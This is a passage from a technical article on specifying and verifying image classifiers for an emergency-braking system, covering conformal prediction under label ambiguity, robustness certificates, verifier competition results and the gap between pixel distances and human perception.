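Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random from the expert distribution. A case with 60% for one condition and 40% for another enters the calibration set ten times, on average six times with the first label and four times with the second. This raised the average coverage of expert opinion to 73% and the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The larger sets reflect what the dermatologists thought more accurately.

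The guaranteed coverage is lower than the coverage measured in the experiment. Each calibration case now appears ten times and the new case only once, so the cases are no longer exchangeable, and Stutz and colleagues can prove a coverage of only 1 − 2α, which is 46% here. Drawing a single label per case restores the guarantee of 1 − α, but the coverage then depends more on which labels are drawn. A third version sets aside some calibration cases to correct for the repetition and guarantees (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ can be very small.

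Even the full guarantee covers expert opinions only on average over all cases. If experts put a tenth of their weight on melanoma for one patient, a valid set may still leave melanoma out. The guarantee also applies to the experts' opinions rather than to the disease itself, which doctors often cannot establish without invasive and expensive tests.

The method also depends on how people's answers were collected. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) found that annotators' habits had reduced the variation in the recorded answers for ambiguous galaxies, so the sets hardly reflected the ambiguity. It suggests asking annotators how confident they are and weighting their answers accordingly.

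The usual check on a network's confidence is whether, for example, it is right on 80% of the pictures where its score is 0.8. Disagreement complicates this check too, because "right" has no clear meaning when people give different answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the check by comparing each prediction with one randomly chosen annotator's answer, and adds measures that compare the network's scores with the whole distribution of answers.

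### What a brake can do with {pedestrian, shadow}

A controller has to turn a set of labels into an action. Suppose that braking hard for a shadow has a loss of 1, hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, and the right action has a loss of 0. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the controller has only the set and its coverage, the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the labels in the set gives the best result that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − α. For {pedestrian, shadow}, the worst-case loss is 1 with braking and 1,000 without, so the car brakes. It also brakes for {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the uncertainty about the label does no harm because braking is right for both.

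This rule ignores how likely each label is. With the threshold from the worked example, the car brakes just as hard when the network gives "pedestrian" 0.21 as when it gives 0.79. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that prediction sets, unlike single predictions, come without a quantitative assessment of risk. If many shadows produce the set {pedestrian, shadow}, the car will brake hard for many shadows, which SMIRK's requirements forbid. A milder action can help if there is time. Four seconds before a collision, the car could slow down gently and process more frames.

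The set {shadow} is more dangerous, because the rule then tells the car to do nothing. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) objects that the rule gives no incentive to hedge against cases where the right label is outside the set. If the probability of a pedestrian is α when the set is {shadow}, the expected loss is 1,000α for doing nothing and 1 − α for braking. Doing nothing is better only if α is below about 0.1%. With α = 10%, a controller that applied the guarantee literally would have to brake every time the set was {shadow}.

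Marginal coverage doesn't even ensure that sets like {shadow} are wrong at most a fraction α of the time. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) therefore requires coverage to hold separately for each action, among the cases where the controller takes it. For a braking system, this would limit how often a pedestrian is present when the car does nothing, which is much closer to what engineers want. The tradeoff is that borderline pictures may need larger sets or make the controller fall back on a default action.

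Engineers still face this choice when the network abstains, because the car must either brake or not. Suppose the network abstains on 21% of pictures and is wrong on at most 1% of the rest. Braking at every abstention would make the car unusable, but if the car never brakes when the network abstains, it can fail to brake for every pedestrian in that 21% without violating the guarantee. When SMIRK's separate check rejects an image as unlike the training data, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. An attentive driver may well brake in time, but has only seconds to do so.

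Finally, a system can assign a set of labels only to an object it has found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for detectors, which have to find objects in a picture before naming them. The guarantee includes missed objects only if engineers also calibrate the threshold for reporting an object, or enlarge the detector's boxes until they cover what it missed. Enlarging the boxes fails when the detector finds nothing in the picture. In SMIRK, the radar determines where the network looks, so calibrating the network cannot protect a pedestrian whom the radar has missed.

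## Robustness to small pixel changes as a substitute specification

Local robustness is the most common proxy specification. It lets a verification tool prove that a classifier gives the same label to every picture within a set distance of a given one, whereas the guarantees for prediction sets and abstention hold on average over pictures.

### Distances, balls and a hidden premise

To measure the distance between two pictures x and x′, a tool subtracts one from the other, number by number, and combines the differences using a formula called a norm. Two norms are common:

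- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, is the largest change to any single number.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖x′ − x‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The images within distance ε of x form a ball around x. Local robustness at x with radius ε means:

for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255, each pixel value can stay the same or move up or down one step on the 256-level brightness scale, independently of the others. Around an MNIST-sized picture, this ball contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean size of the whole change. With a radius of 0.56, an attacker can change one pixel by 0.56 or all 784 pixels by 0.02 each.

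*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines the property for a family of norms but then uses ℓ∞, as is usual in this field. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead measures a change by the number of pixels altered, and lets each altered pixel take any value.

Using local robustness as a proxy for agreement with people assumes that people give every image in the ball the same label, O(x′) = O(x). If they do, and the classifier labels x correctly, a proof of robustness shows that f(x′) = O(x′) throughout the ball. Such a proof would establish a small part of the ideal requirement, covering a huge number of images with a single human label. The assumption is plausible at a radius of 1/255, where people can hardly see the change, but it can fail at larger radii.

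### Robustness everywhere

Local robustness concerns one image x, and Seshia and colleagues define global robustness as local robustness at every x. Taken literally, this is far too strong. A camera frame with a pedestrian can be turned into one without in at most 255 steps, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level per step. If no step may change the label, both frames must get the same label. The same argument applies to any two pictures, so only a classifier that gives every picture the same label is globally robust.

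Researchers therefore weaken the requirement. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) allows the outputs for two inputs within ε of each other to differ by a small amount δ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) requires robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with confidence, which leaves a buffer of uncertain images between labels.

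These versions are harder to prove than local robustness, where x is fixed and the tool only has to check the possible values of x′. Both images can vary in global robustness, so the tool has to compare two runs of the network. According to *Differential Zonotopes*, earlier methods for the confidence-based version scale poorly.

### A proof for a linear score

Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values x₁ and x₂, and the classifier labels it "pedestrian" if the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is positive. The weights are w = (3, −2) and the constant is b = −0.5. For x = (0.6, 0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5.

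To find the lowest score in an ℓ∞ ball, move each pixel as far as possible in the direction that lowers the score. Lowering x₁ by ε costs 3ε, and raising x₂ by ε costs 2ε, so the worst case is

0.5 − 5ε.

At ε = 0.05 the worst case is 0.25, which is positive, so the label is certified. At ε = 0.12 it is −0.1, and the picture (0.48, 0.52) is a counterexample. The same proof certifies the label for any radius below 0.1. With the ℓ2 norm, the worst case is 0.5 − √13·ε, which stays positive up to a radius of about 0.139.

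This calculation also shows why tiny changes can be so damaging. With ℓ∞, the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels. If a picture has 150,528 numbers and each has a weight of 0.01, changing every number by 1/255 can shift the score by 5.9.

A classifier with many labels computes a score for each. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains that it is enough to prove that the right label's score stays higher than every other label's score throughout the ball.

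### A proof through one layer

Networks are harder because of functions like max(0, z), known as ReLU. Keep the picture (0.6, 0.4) and take a radius of 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. A small network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.05.

Interval bounds track the range of possible values at each step. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, so does h₁. Since x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, which is too low to prove robustness. The true minimum is higher because h₁ is 0 only at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where h₂ is also 0, but interval bounds treat h₁ and h₂ as independent.

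Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by bounding each value with a linear formula in the pixels. Here h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, because that difference is never negative. The graph of h₂ has a bend, so the tool draws a straight line above it:

h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2 + 0.1.

Substituting this gives a score of at least 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.45. By the rule for linear scores, the minimum of this bound is −0.05, which is much closer but still not a proof.

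Branch and bound splits the problem at the bend. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative or zero, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ − x₂ + 0.05. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive, the score simplifies to 1.05 − 2x₂. The score is at least 0.05 in both cases, so the label is certified.

Every split can double the number of cases, so fifty undecided units could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion. In practice, good linear bounds settle many cases early, so tools combine these bounds with splitting and put a lot of effort into choosing what to split next.

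### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It builds a new classifier g from f. To label x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the picture and returns the label that f gives most often. If f returns that label with probability at least p > 1/2, then g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

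σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the picture by a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share p of the original cloud, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, the share at r = 0.3 is still at least 87%.

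Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it. It picks a label using a few noisy copies, runs f on a fresh batch, and computes the same exact binomial bound that engineers use for disagreement rates. If all 688 fresh copies get that label, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which comes from the random noise, not from the choice of test pictures.

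This works for a network of any size and design, but it has several drawbacks. The certificate applies to g, so a car would have to run the network hundreds of times for each frame. The network must also recognise objects through the noise. Certifying a large radius takes many noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius is only about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, a radius of 0.58 allows a change of less than half a brightness level per number if the attacker spreads it evenly.

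### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition for verification tools is the best measure of what exact proofs can achieve. Ladner and colleagues use the ONNX format for the networks and the VNN-LIB language for the properties. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For local robustness, this is an image whose pixels all fall within given ranges and for which some other label scores highest. A tool proves the property by showing that no such image exists.

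The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

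Nearly a third of these problems were about classifying sentences, so the overall score says little about images. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of image problems:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
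| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA (digits, house numbers, small photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. In the VGGNet16 problems, anywhere from one pixel to the whole image can change. Fifteen of the proofs took less than half a minute each, and the other three took over 17 minutes each. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, but they use more types of operations that are hard to bound.

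These figures also don't measure how often a network is robust, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems exclude pictures on which a basic method succeeds. The transformer problems also exclude pictures for which a counterexample was found.

That filtering makes it hard to interpret the result of one tool, ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in roughly a second each. α,β-CROWN proved only 123, with a limit of 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers, because it contains few if any counterexamples that could contradict a false proof. ACT's perfect score needs checking, since it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce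 a proof that other software can check.

### What the new specification language can express

The 2026 competition also introduced a new version of the specification language. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that the old version could describe only one network with one input and one output. It had no official grammar either, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. A specification in the new version can refer to:

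- several networks, or several copies of the same one;
- several inputs and outputs, such as a picture with data about it going in, and a box and label scores coming out;
- values computed inside the network;
- the type of number the network uses, such as 32-bit floating point.

Engineers can specify global robustness directly by using two copies of a network. They require the two input images to differ by at most ε and search for a pair whose outputs differ too much. Previously, they had to merge the copies into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. The competition included 100 problems that compare two runs or two networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. These problems all used the small networks that advise aircraft.

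Roy and colleagues also let specification writers declare numbers "real", which permits tools to ignore rounding errors. Writers who do this accept that the proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

The conditions are still comparisons and simple arithmetic on a network's inputs, outputs or intermediate values, so the new version doesn't help engineers define a pedestrian.

### The case for checking robustness

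Local robustness has several advantages as a proxy. It is exact, so people can't disagree about whether a proof establishes it. It needs no new human labels, because the label at the centre applies to the whole ball. It covers every attack that stays within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The substitute specification also exposes real faults. The traffic-sign problems use three networks that label between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. For each network, the proposers picked three random pictures and five radii, from 1 to 15 brightness levels. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 combinations, mostly within seconds, and proved none of the other nine robust. An engineer can look at each counterexample and judge whether the sign is still easy to read. If it is, the network has a fault that its test accuracy didn't reveal.

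How much such a fault matters depends on the rest of the system. Seshia and colleagues point out that some misclassifications matter more than others.

### When the centre has the wrong label

Many definitions of robustness, including the one in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), require the network to give every image in the ball the same label that it gives the centre. If the network labels a pedestrian in the centre image as a shadow, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every image in the ball.

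The usual remedy is to count only pictures that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the label is right and a tool has proved it robust. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks that engineers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier:

| Pictures | Radius (ℓ∞) | Labelled correctly | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 84% | 66% |
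| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41% | 28% |

Training for robustness makes a network much less accurate on unaltered pictures. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabelled only 6.5% of pictures in 2017, while the network trained for a radius of 8/255 mislabels 43%, far too many for an emergency brake. Slow proofs account for only a small part of the gap between the last two columns. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems across six such networks.

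Certified accuracy is a much better measure than robustness alone, because it also requires the network's answer to match the human label. Engineers can also use it to make statistical claims. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures were a fresh random sample, a result of 66% would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the network is correct and provably robust on at least 65% of such pictures. There would be no guarantee for the remaining third.

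### Pictures outside the balls

Ideally, engineers would verify the balls around all the images that matter. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that these balls have no formal characterisation, so researchers use balls around test-set images instead. The original specification problem remains, because nobody can define which pixel arrays are realistic views of a road.

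The balls are also extremely small compared with the variety of real pictures. A new camera frame lies inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 only if every pixel value is within one brightness level of the corresponding value in the test picture. If a pedestrian takes a step or a cloud passes, many values change by far more than that, so a car will almost never record a frame that lies in an already verified ball. Proofs on test pictures are evidence that the network is generally stable, much as test results are evidence that it is generally accurate, but they don't guarantee stability on frames outside the verified balls.

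One solution is to compute the certificate while the system is running. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use networks with a function for certifying each output. Such a function can use a bound on how fast the scores change as the picture changes. In the two-pixel linear example, the score changes by at most 5 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so the function can immediately certify any picture with a score above 5ε, even one nobody has seen before. Tobler and colleagues found that earlier certifiers of this kind could issue false certificates that an attacker could exploit, partly because they relied on approximations that don't guarantee a valid bound. They wrote a new certifier and proved the program itself correct.

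A car with such a program could check, for each frame, whether a small alteration could have changed the label. It could then be more cautious with uncertified frames, for example by slowing down. But the program uses only the network's scores and weights, so it will also certify a frame in which the network wrongly labels a pedestrian as a shadow with high confidence.

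## Why distance between pixels does not track what people see

A proof of local robustness bears on agreement with people only if people give every image in the ball the same label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on handwritten digits and found that it can fail badly, even for a network with a valid certificate. They also proved that constructing a distance that fully matches human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

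### Too sensitive or too invariant

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x), and an altered image x* within distance ε of it. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of failure:

- x* is a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The classifier changes its answer, and the definition assumes that people would not change theirs.
- x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but people give x* a different label. (If people can't label x* at all, it doesn't count.)

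Local robustness rules out sensitivity examples within ε by definition, but it does nothing against invariance examples.

A check for one kind of failure can miss the other entirely. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point is labelled by the sphere it is on. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten of the 500 coordinates. It still gets nearly 100% of random test points right.

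An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates. The classifier then wrongly places it on the inner sphere, which is a sensitivity failure. Starting from the inner sphere, the attacker can add length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier's prediction does not change, which is an invariance failure. Sensitivity attacks always fail on the inner sphere and invariance attacks on the outer one, so someone who ran only one kind would wrongly conclude that half of the points were safe.

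### When a distance is aligned with people

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with O if, for all images x, x₁ and x₂,

O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x) together imply d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

Pixel norms fall far short of placing every picture closer to all the pictures with its own label than to any picture with another label. For example, sliding an 8 a few pixels sideways changes many pixels but leaves it an 8, while erasing a short piece of its outline changes only a few and can turn it into a 3.

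Without alignment, no choice of radius is right. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image with a different human label. If the distance is misaligned at x, some image x₁ with the same label as x lies at least that far away. A ball around x with a radius below ε*(x) leaves out x₁, so a robust classifier may still mislabel it. A ball with a radius of ε*(x) or more includes an image with a different label, which a robust classifier has to mislabel. Too large a radius is worse for verification, because the verifier then certifies at least one mistake.

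### Why finding an aligned distance is as hard as classifying

The obvious fix is to replace the pixel norm with an aligned distance. Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues shows what this would require. Anyone who had an aligned distance d could build a classifier by collecting one labelled example for each class, a₁ for "0", a₂ for "1" and so on, and giving any new image x the label of the nearest example under d.

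This rule is always right. If people would label x "3", only the example of a 3 has the same label as x. Alignment implies that this example is strictly closer to x than any of the others, so the rule returns "3". Ten labelled pictures and ten distance calculations would therefore be enough to reproduce O on every possible handwritten digit.

The set of examples contains no picture that people can't label, so the rule also gives labels to noise, which the ideal requirement allows.

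Conversely, given a perfect classifier f, we can construct an aligned distance by defining d(x, x′) as 0 if f gives both images the same label and 1 otherwise. A method for building either one therefore yields the other, so looking for the distance first does not avoid the original problem.

The argument also works for distances that are only roughly aligned. If the nearest example has the right label for 99% of images, then labeling each image by its nearest example gives a classifier with a disagreement rate of 1%. Conversely, the distance built from an imperfect f can misorder two images by their distance from a third only if f mislabels at least one of the three. A nearly aligned distance is therefore about as hard to get as a nearly perfect classifier.

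But local robustness requires much less than alignment. A norm can serve as a proxy if, at some radius, people give the same label to every image in the ball around each image that engineers check. Lemma 4 permits such balls, but it means they can't grow to cover everything people would call a 3 unless somebody has already solved the task of recognising 3s. Someone still has to show people the images in the ball to find out whether a given radius is safe.

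### The study on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks still classified images correctly after large pixel changes, and many researchers therefore considered it close to solved. They wrote a program that searches for the smallest change to an image that would make people label it differently. Given an 8, for example, the program slightly rotates, shifts, stretches and shears training pictures of other digits and picks the one closest to the 8. It then makes the 8 more like that picture.

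One version of the program is allowed to change any pixel by any amount but is designed to change few of them. It compares the two pictures, groups the differing pixels into clusters and keeps only the clusters it needs, using a trained image generator to assess which result looks most like a real digit. The successful pictures had an average of 25.9 changed pixels out of 784. Another version is allowed to change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits.

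Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Change | Made by | Pictures whose human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Few pixels, any amount | program | 55% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
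| All pixels, up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| All pixels, up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The people labeled the unaltered digits reliably. All of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the result depends on the search. When the program fails to find another digit in a ball, the ball may still contain one. At a radius of 0.4, an editor can fade white strokes to 0.6 and raise the black around them to 0.4, so an unwanted stroke almost disappears. At 0.5, every ball contains the same uniform grey picture, so no classifier could be robust around two digits with different labels.

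### A correct proof of the wrong property

One network in the study had a certificate for this radius. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of the test pictures, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 would not alter the network's correct label.

The certificate held up on the 100 pictures that the program had altered within 0.4, where the network gave the original label 96% of the time. But people now labeled many of these pictures differently, so the network agreed with them on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people on only 12%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

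The proof was correct, but the unproved premise that O is constant within a distance of 0.4 was wrong. The specification required the label to stay the same throughout the ball, and it did, even on pictures where it should have changed. A better verifier would have confirmed the same result faster, but only people looking at the pictures could find the fault in the premise.

For 44 of the 50 digits, the ball contains a handmade picture that people read as a different digit. No classifier can therefore be robust around those 44 digits and also agree with people everywhere in the ball.

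Networks without certificates had the same problem. Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist such changes, kept the original label on 60% of test pictures under the strongest attacks of size 0.4 that its designers tried. On the pictures whose human label had changed, it agreed with people 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary network with no defence. These percentages are rough because they come from only a few dozen pictures per attack, but every defended network in the study did worse than the ordinary one on all three kinds of automated attack.

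Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of how a network can become so insensitive. Suppose it first rounds every pixel to black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. Most pixels in MNIST are already close to black or white, so small changes disappear in the rounding and the network is very robust to them. But a stroke drawn in 40% grey on a black background also disappears, so a person may see a 4 where the network receives a 1.

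Such a network still scores well on test pictures because MNIST's digits are all centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the altered digits never turn up among them. Tidy data also contain shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people can hardly tell whether something is an 8 from the number of bright pixels, but in MNIST that number predicts 8s fairly well, even after changes of 0.4.

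They make this precise with a small model in which each input has two features. The first, x₁, is +½ or −½, and its sign is the human label. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label almost always in the collected data but only slightly more than half the time in the world. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate on the data, and no change below 1 can flip its answer, so by the usual measure it would be one of the most robust classifiers possible. But a change just above ½ can flip the human label, so an attacker with a budget of 0.99 can make this classifier wrong every time.

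### How much carries over to photographs

The argument about radii and Lemma 4 hold for every kind of image, because neither depends on any property of digits. They don't establish the radius at which the problem begins, which has to be found empirically. Nobody can certify networks for photographs at radii anywhere near the 0.4 certified for digits.

Tramèr and colleagues show that pixel norms don't match human perception of photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 change of 19, and found that random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite earlier work showing that an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and that changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Some researchers had tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to ignore even larger changes, of 32/255.

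An ℓ2 distance of 19 is more than thirty times the radius of 0.58 in the earlier example of randomized smoothing. But adding a small object can change an image by much less. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 4 × 10 pixels, which is 120 numbers in a colour picture, and each number differs by 0.05 from the road behind. The ℓ2 distance between the frames with and without the pedestrian is then 0.05 × √120 ≈ 0.55. A certificate of radius 0.58 for the empty road would therefore prove that the network misses the pedestrian. If people can still see the pedestrian, the certificate proves that the network violates the ideal requirement.

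### The plateau near 90%

The best-studied benchmark for robustness on photographs uses CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Researchers run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 10,000 test pictures and count how many the network still labels correctly. Passing this test doesn't prove that every other attack would fail, so the scores are much higher than the certified accuracy of 35% at the same radius.

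In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered pictures. They also asked how far the approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

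where L is the loss under attack, N the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. (In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated pictures.) As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. Even with perfect training pictures, E corresponded to an accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

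To find out why there should be a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled them. The people did about 25% worse than on the unaltered versions of the same pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer fitted their labels.

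The human score is also close to 90%, but it depends on an assumption. People labelled about 64% of the 2,629 pictures correctly, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 right, which gives 90.46% overall. If people mislabelled just 2% of those, the figure would drop to 89%. The network's plateau is extrapolated from scores in the seventies. The close match between the two numbers is therefore partly luck. The finding that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels doesn't depend on how close the two numbers are.

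In about 280 of the invalid pictures (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Robustness and agreement with people conflict on these pictures, which make up nearly 3% of the test set. That is far below the 88% in the handmade digits, but too many for a safety requirement. The true share could be higher, since AutoAttack was designed to fool the network and changed people's answers only by accident. The rest of the invalid pictures were ambiguous. If people really can't label an ambiguous picture, then O(x) = ⊥ and the ideal requirement allows any answer.

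Three judges are very few, and all were from the research team. The pictures are also only 32 × 32 pixels, so people find some of them hard to recognize even before an attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) adds a little informal support. It reports that a lecture audience, given a short list of labels for two pictures altered within 8/255, consistently picked the same wrong labels as the network. One of the published examples turns a picture of a house into one of a road.

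Progress has been slow since then. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) reached 75.28% by suppressing small fluctuations in the values inside the record network. Wu, Song and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*) reached 74.97% with a different type of network. When Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) compared the 98 networks on the benchmark's public leaderboard in July 2026, 75.28% was still the highest score. The radius hasn't changed either. Huang, Chen and Lin (*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, 2026) still train and test their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

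Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people remove the invalid pictures from the benchmark. This raises their network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. It makes the benchmark fairer but doesn't help a verifier, because a proof covers every picture in a ball and people can only remove the ones they have seen.

### Smaller radii and more varied training

The simplest way to avoid Lemma 4 is to use a smaller radius, so that the distance has to sort only the images very close to x correctly. The premise of local robustness is then much more likely to hold, but the robustness proof does not cover the many larger changes that people also ignore.

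Training a network to resist small changes can also make it more likely to miss larger changes that people see. Tramèr and colleagues trained digit networks to resist changes of various sizes up to 0.4. The larger the size, the less often the network agreed with people on invariance examples, and even a network trained at 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The harm extended past the radius where the benefit stopped. Under attacks of size 0.3, a network trained at 0.2 kept the right label on only 6% of pictures, yet it was also more prone than an ordinary network to miss real changes of that size. So a certificate at a small radius can be sound even though the training that made it possible has made the network worse beyond that radius.

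Another approach is to train the network to ignore more of what people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues had the attacker rotate and shift each training digit slightly before changing its pixels. This made shortcuts less useful, because the network could no longer rely on every digit being upright and centred. The resulting networks agreed with people more often. They were also harder to train for large radii, as they should be when the balls contain other digits. They still did worse than an undefended network when the training radius was large.

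Varied training does not get around Lemma 4. It relies on engineers' knowledge that, for example, a slightly rotated 3 is still a 3. That knowledge is a partial specification, and it helps with the changes the engineers think of.

### Putting people into the search

A person can judge which pictures look alike, so a program doesn't have to calculate it. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes a search that uses this judgment. The program makes up to 20 altered versions of a picture and discards those that the network labels the same as the original. A person picks the five that look most like the original, and the program makes the next batch by varying those five. About ten rounds are enough to find a picture that looks very similar to the original but that the network mislabels.

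The method suits people because they are good at saying which pictures look closest but bad at putting a number on how close they look. In a test by Salamati and colleagues, 20 participants made choices that were consistent with one another and could differ from those based on a pixel norm. The researchers also ran the search on a network trained to be robust in the ℓ∞ norm and still found pictures that the network mislabelled but people couldn't tell from the originals.

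This avoids Lemma 4 only because people supply the distance, so nobody has to write it down. It therefore can't be run without people. A dozen questions may be enough to find a counterexample, but a proof would need people's answers for every image in the ball. The same obstacle stops a verifier from using O directly.

### Distances learned from human judgements

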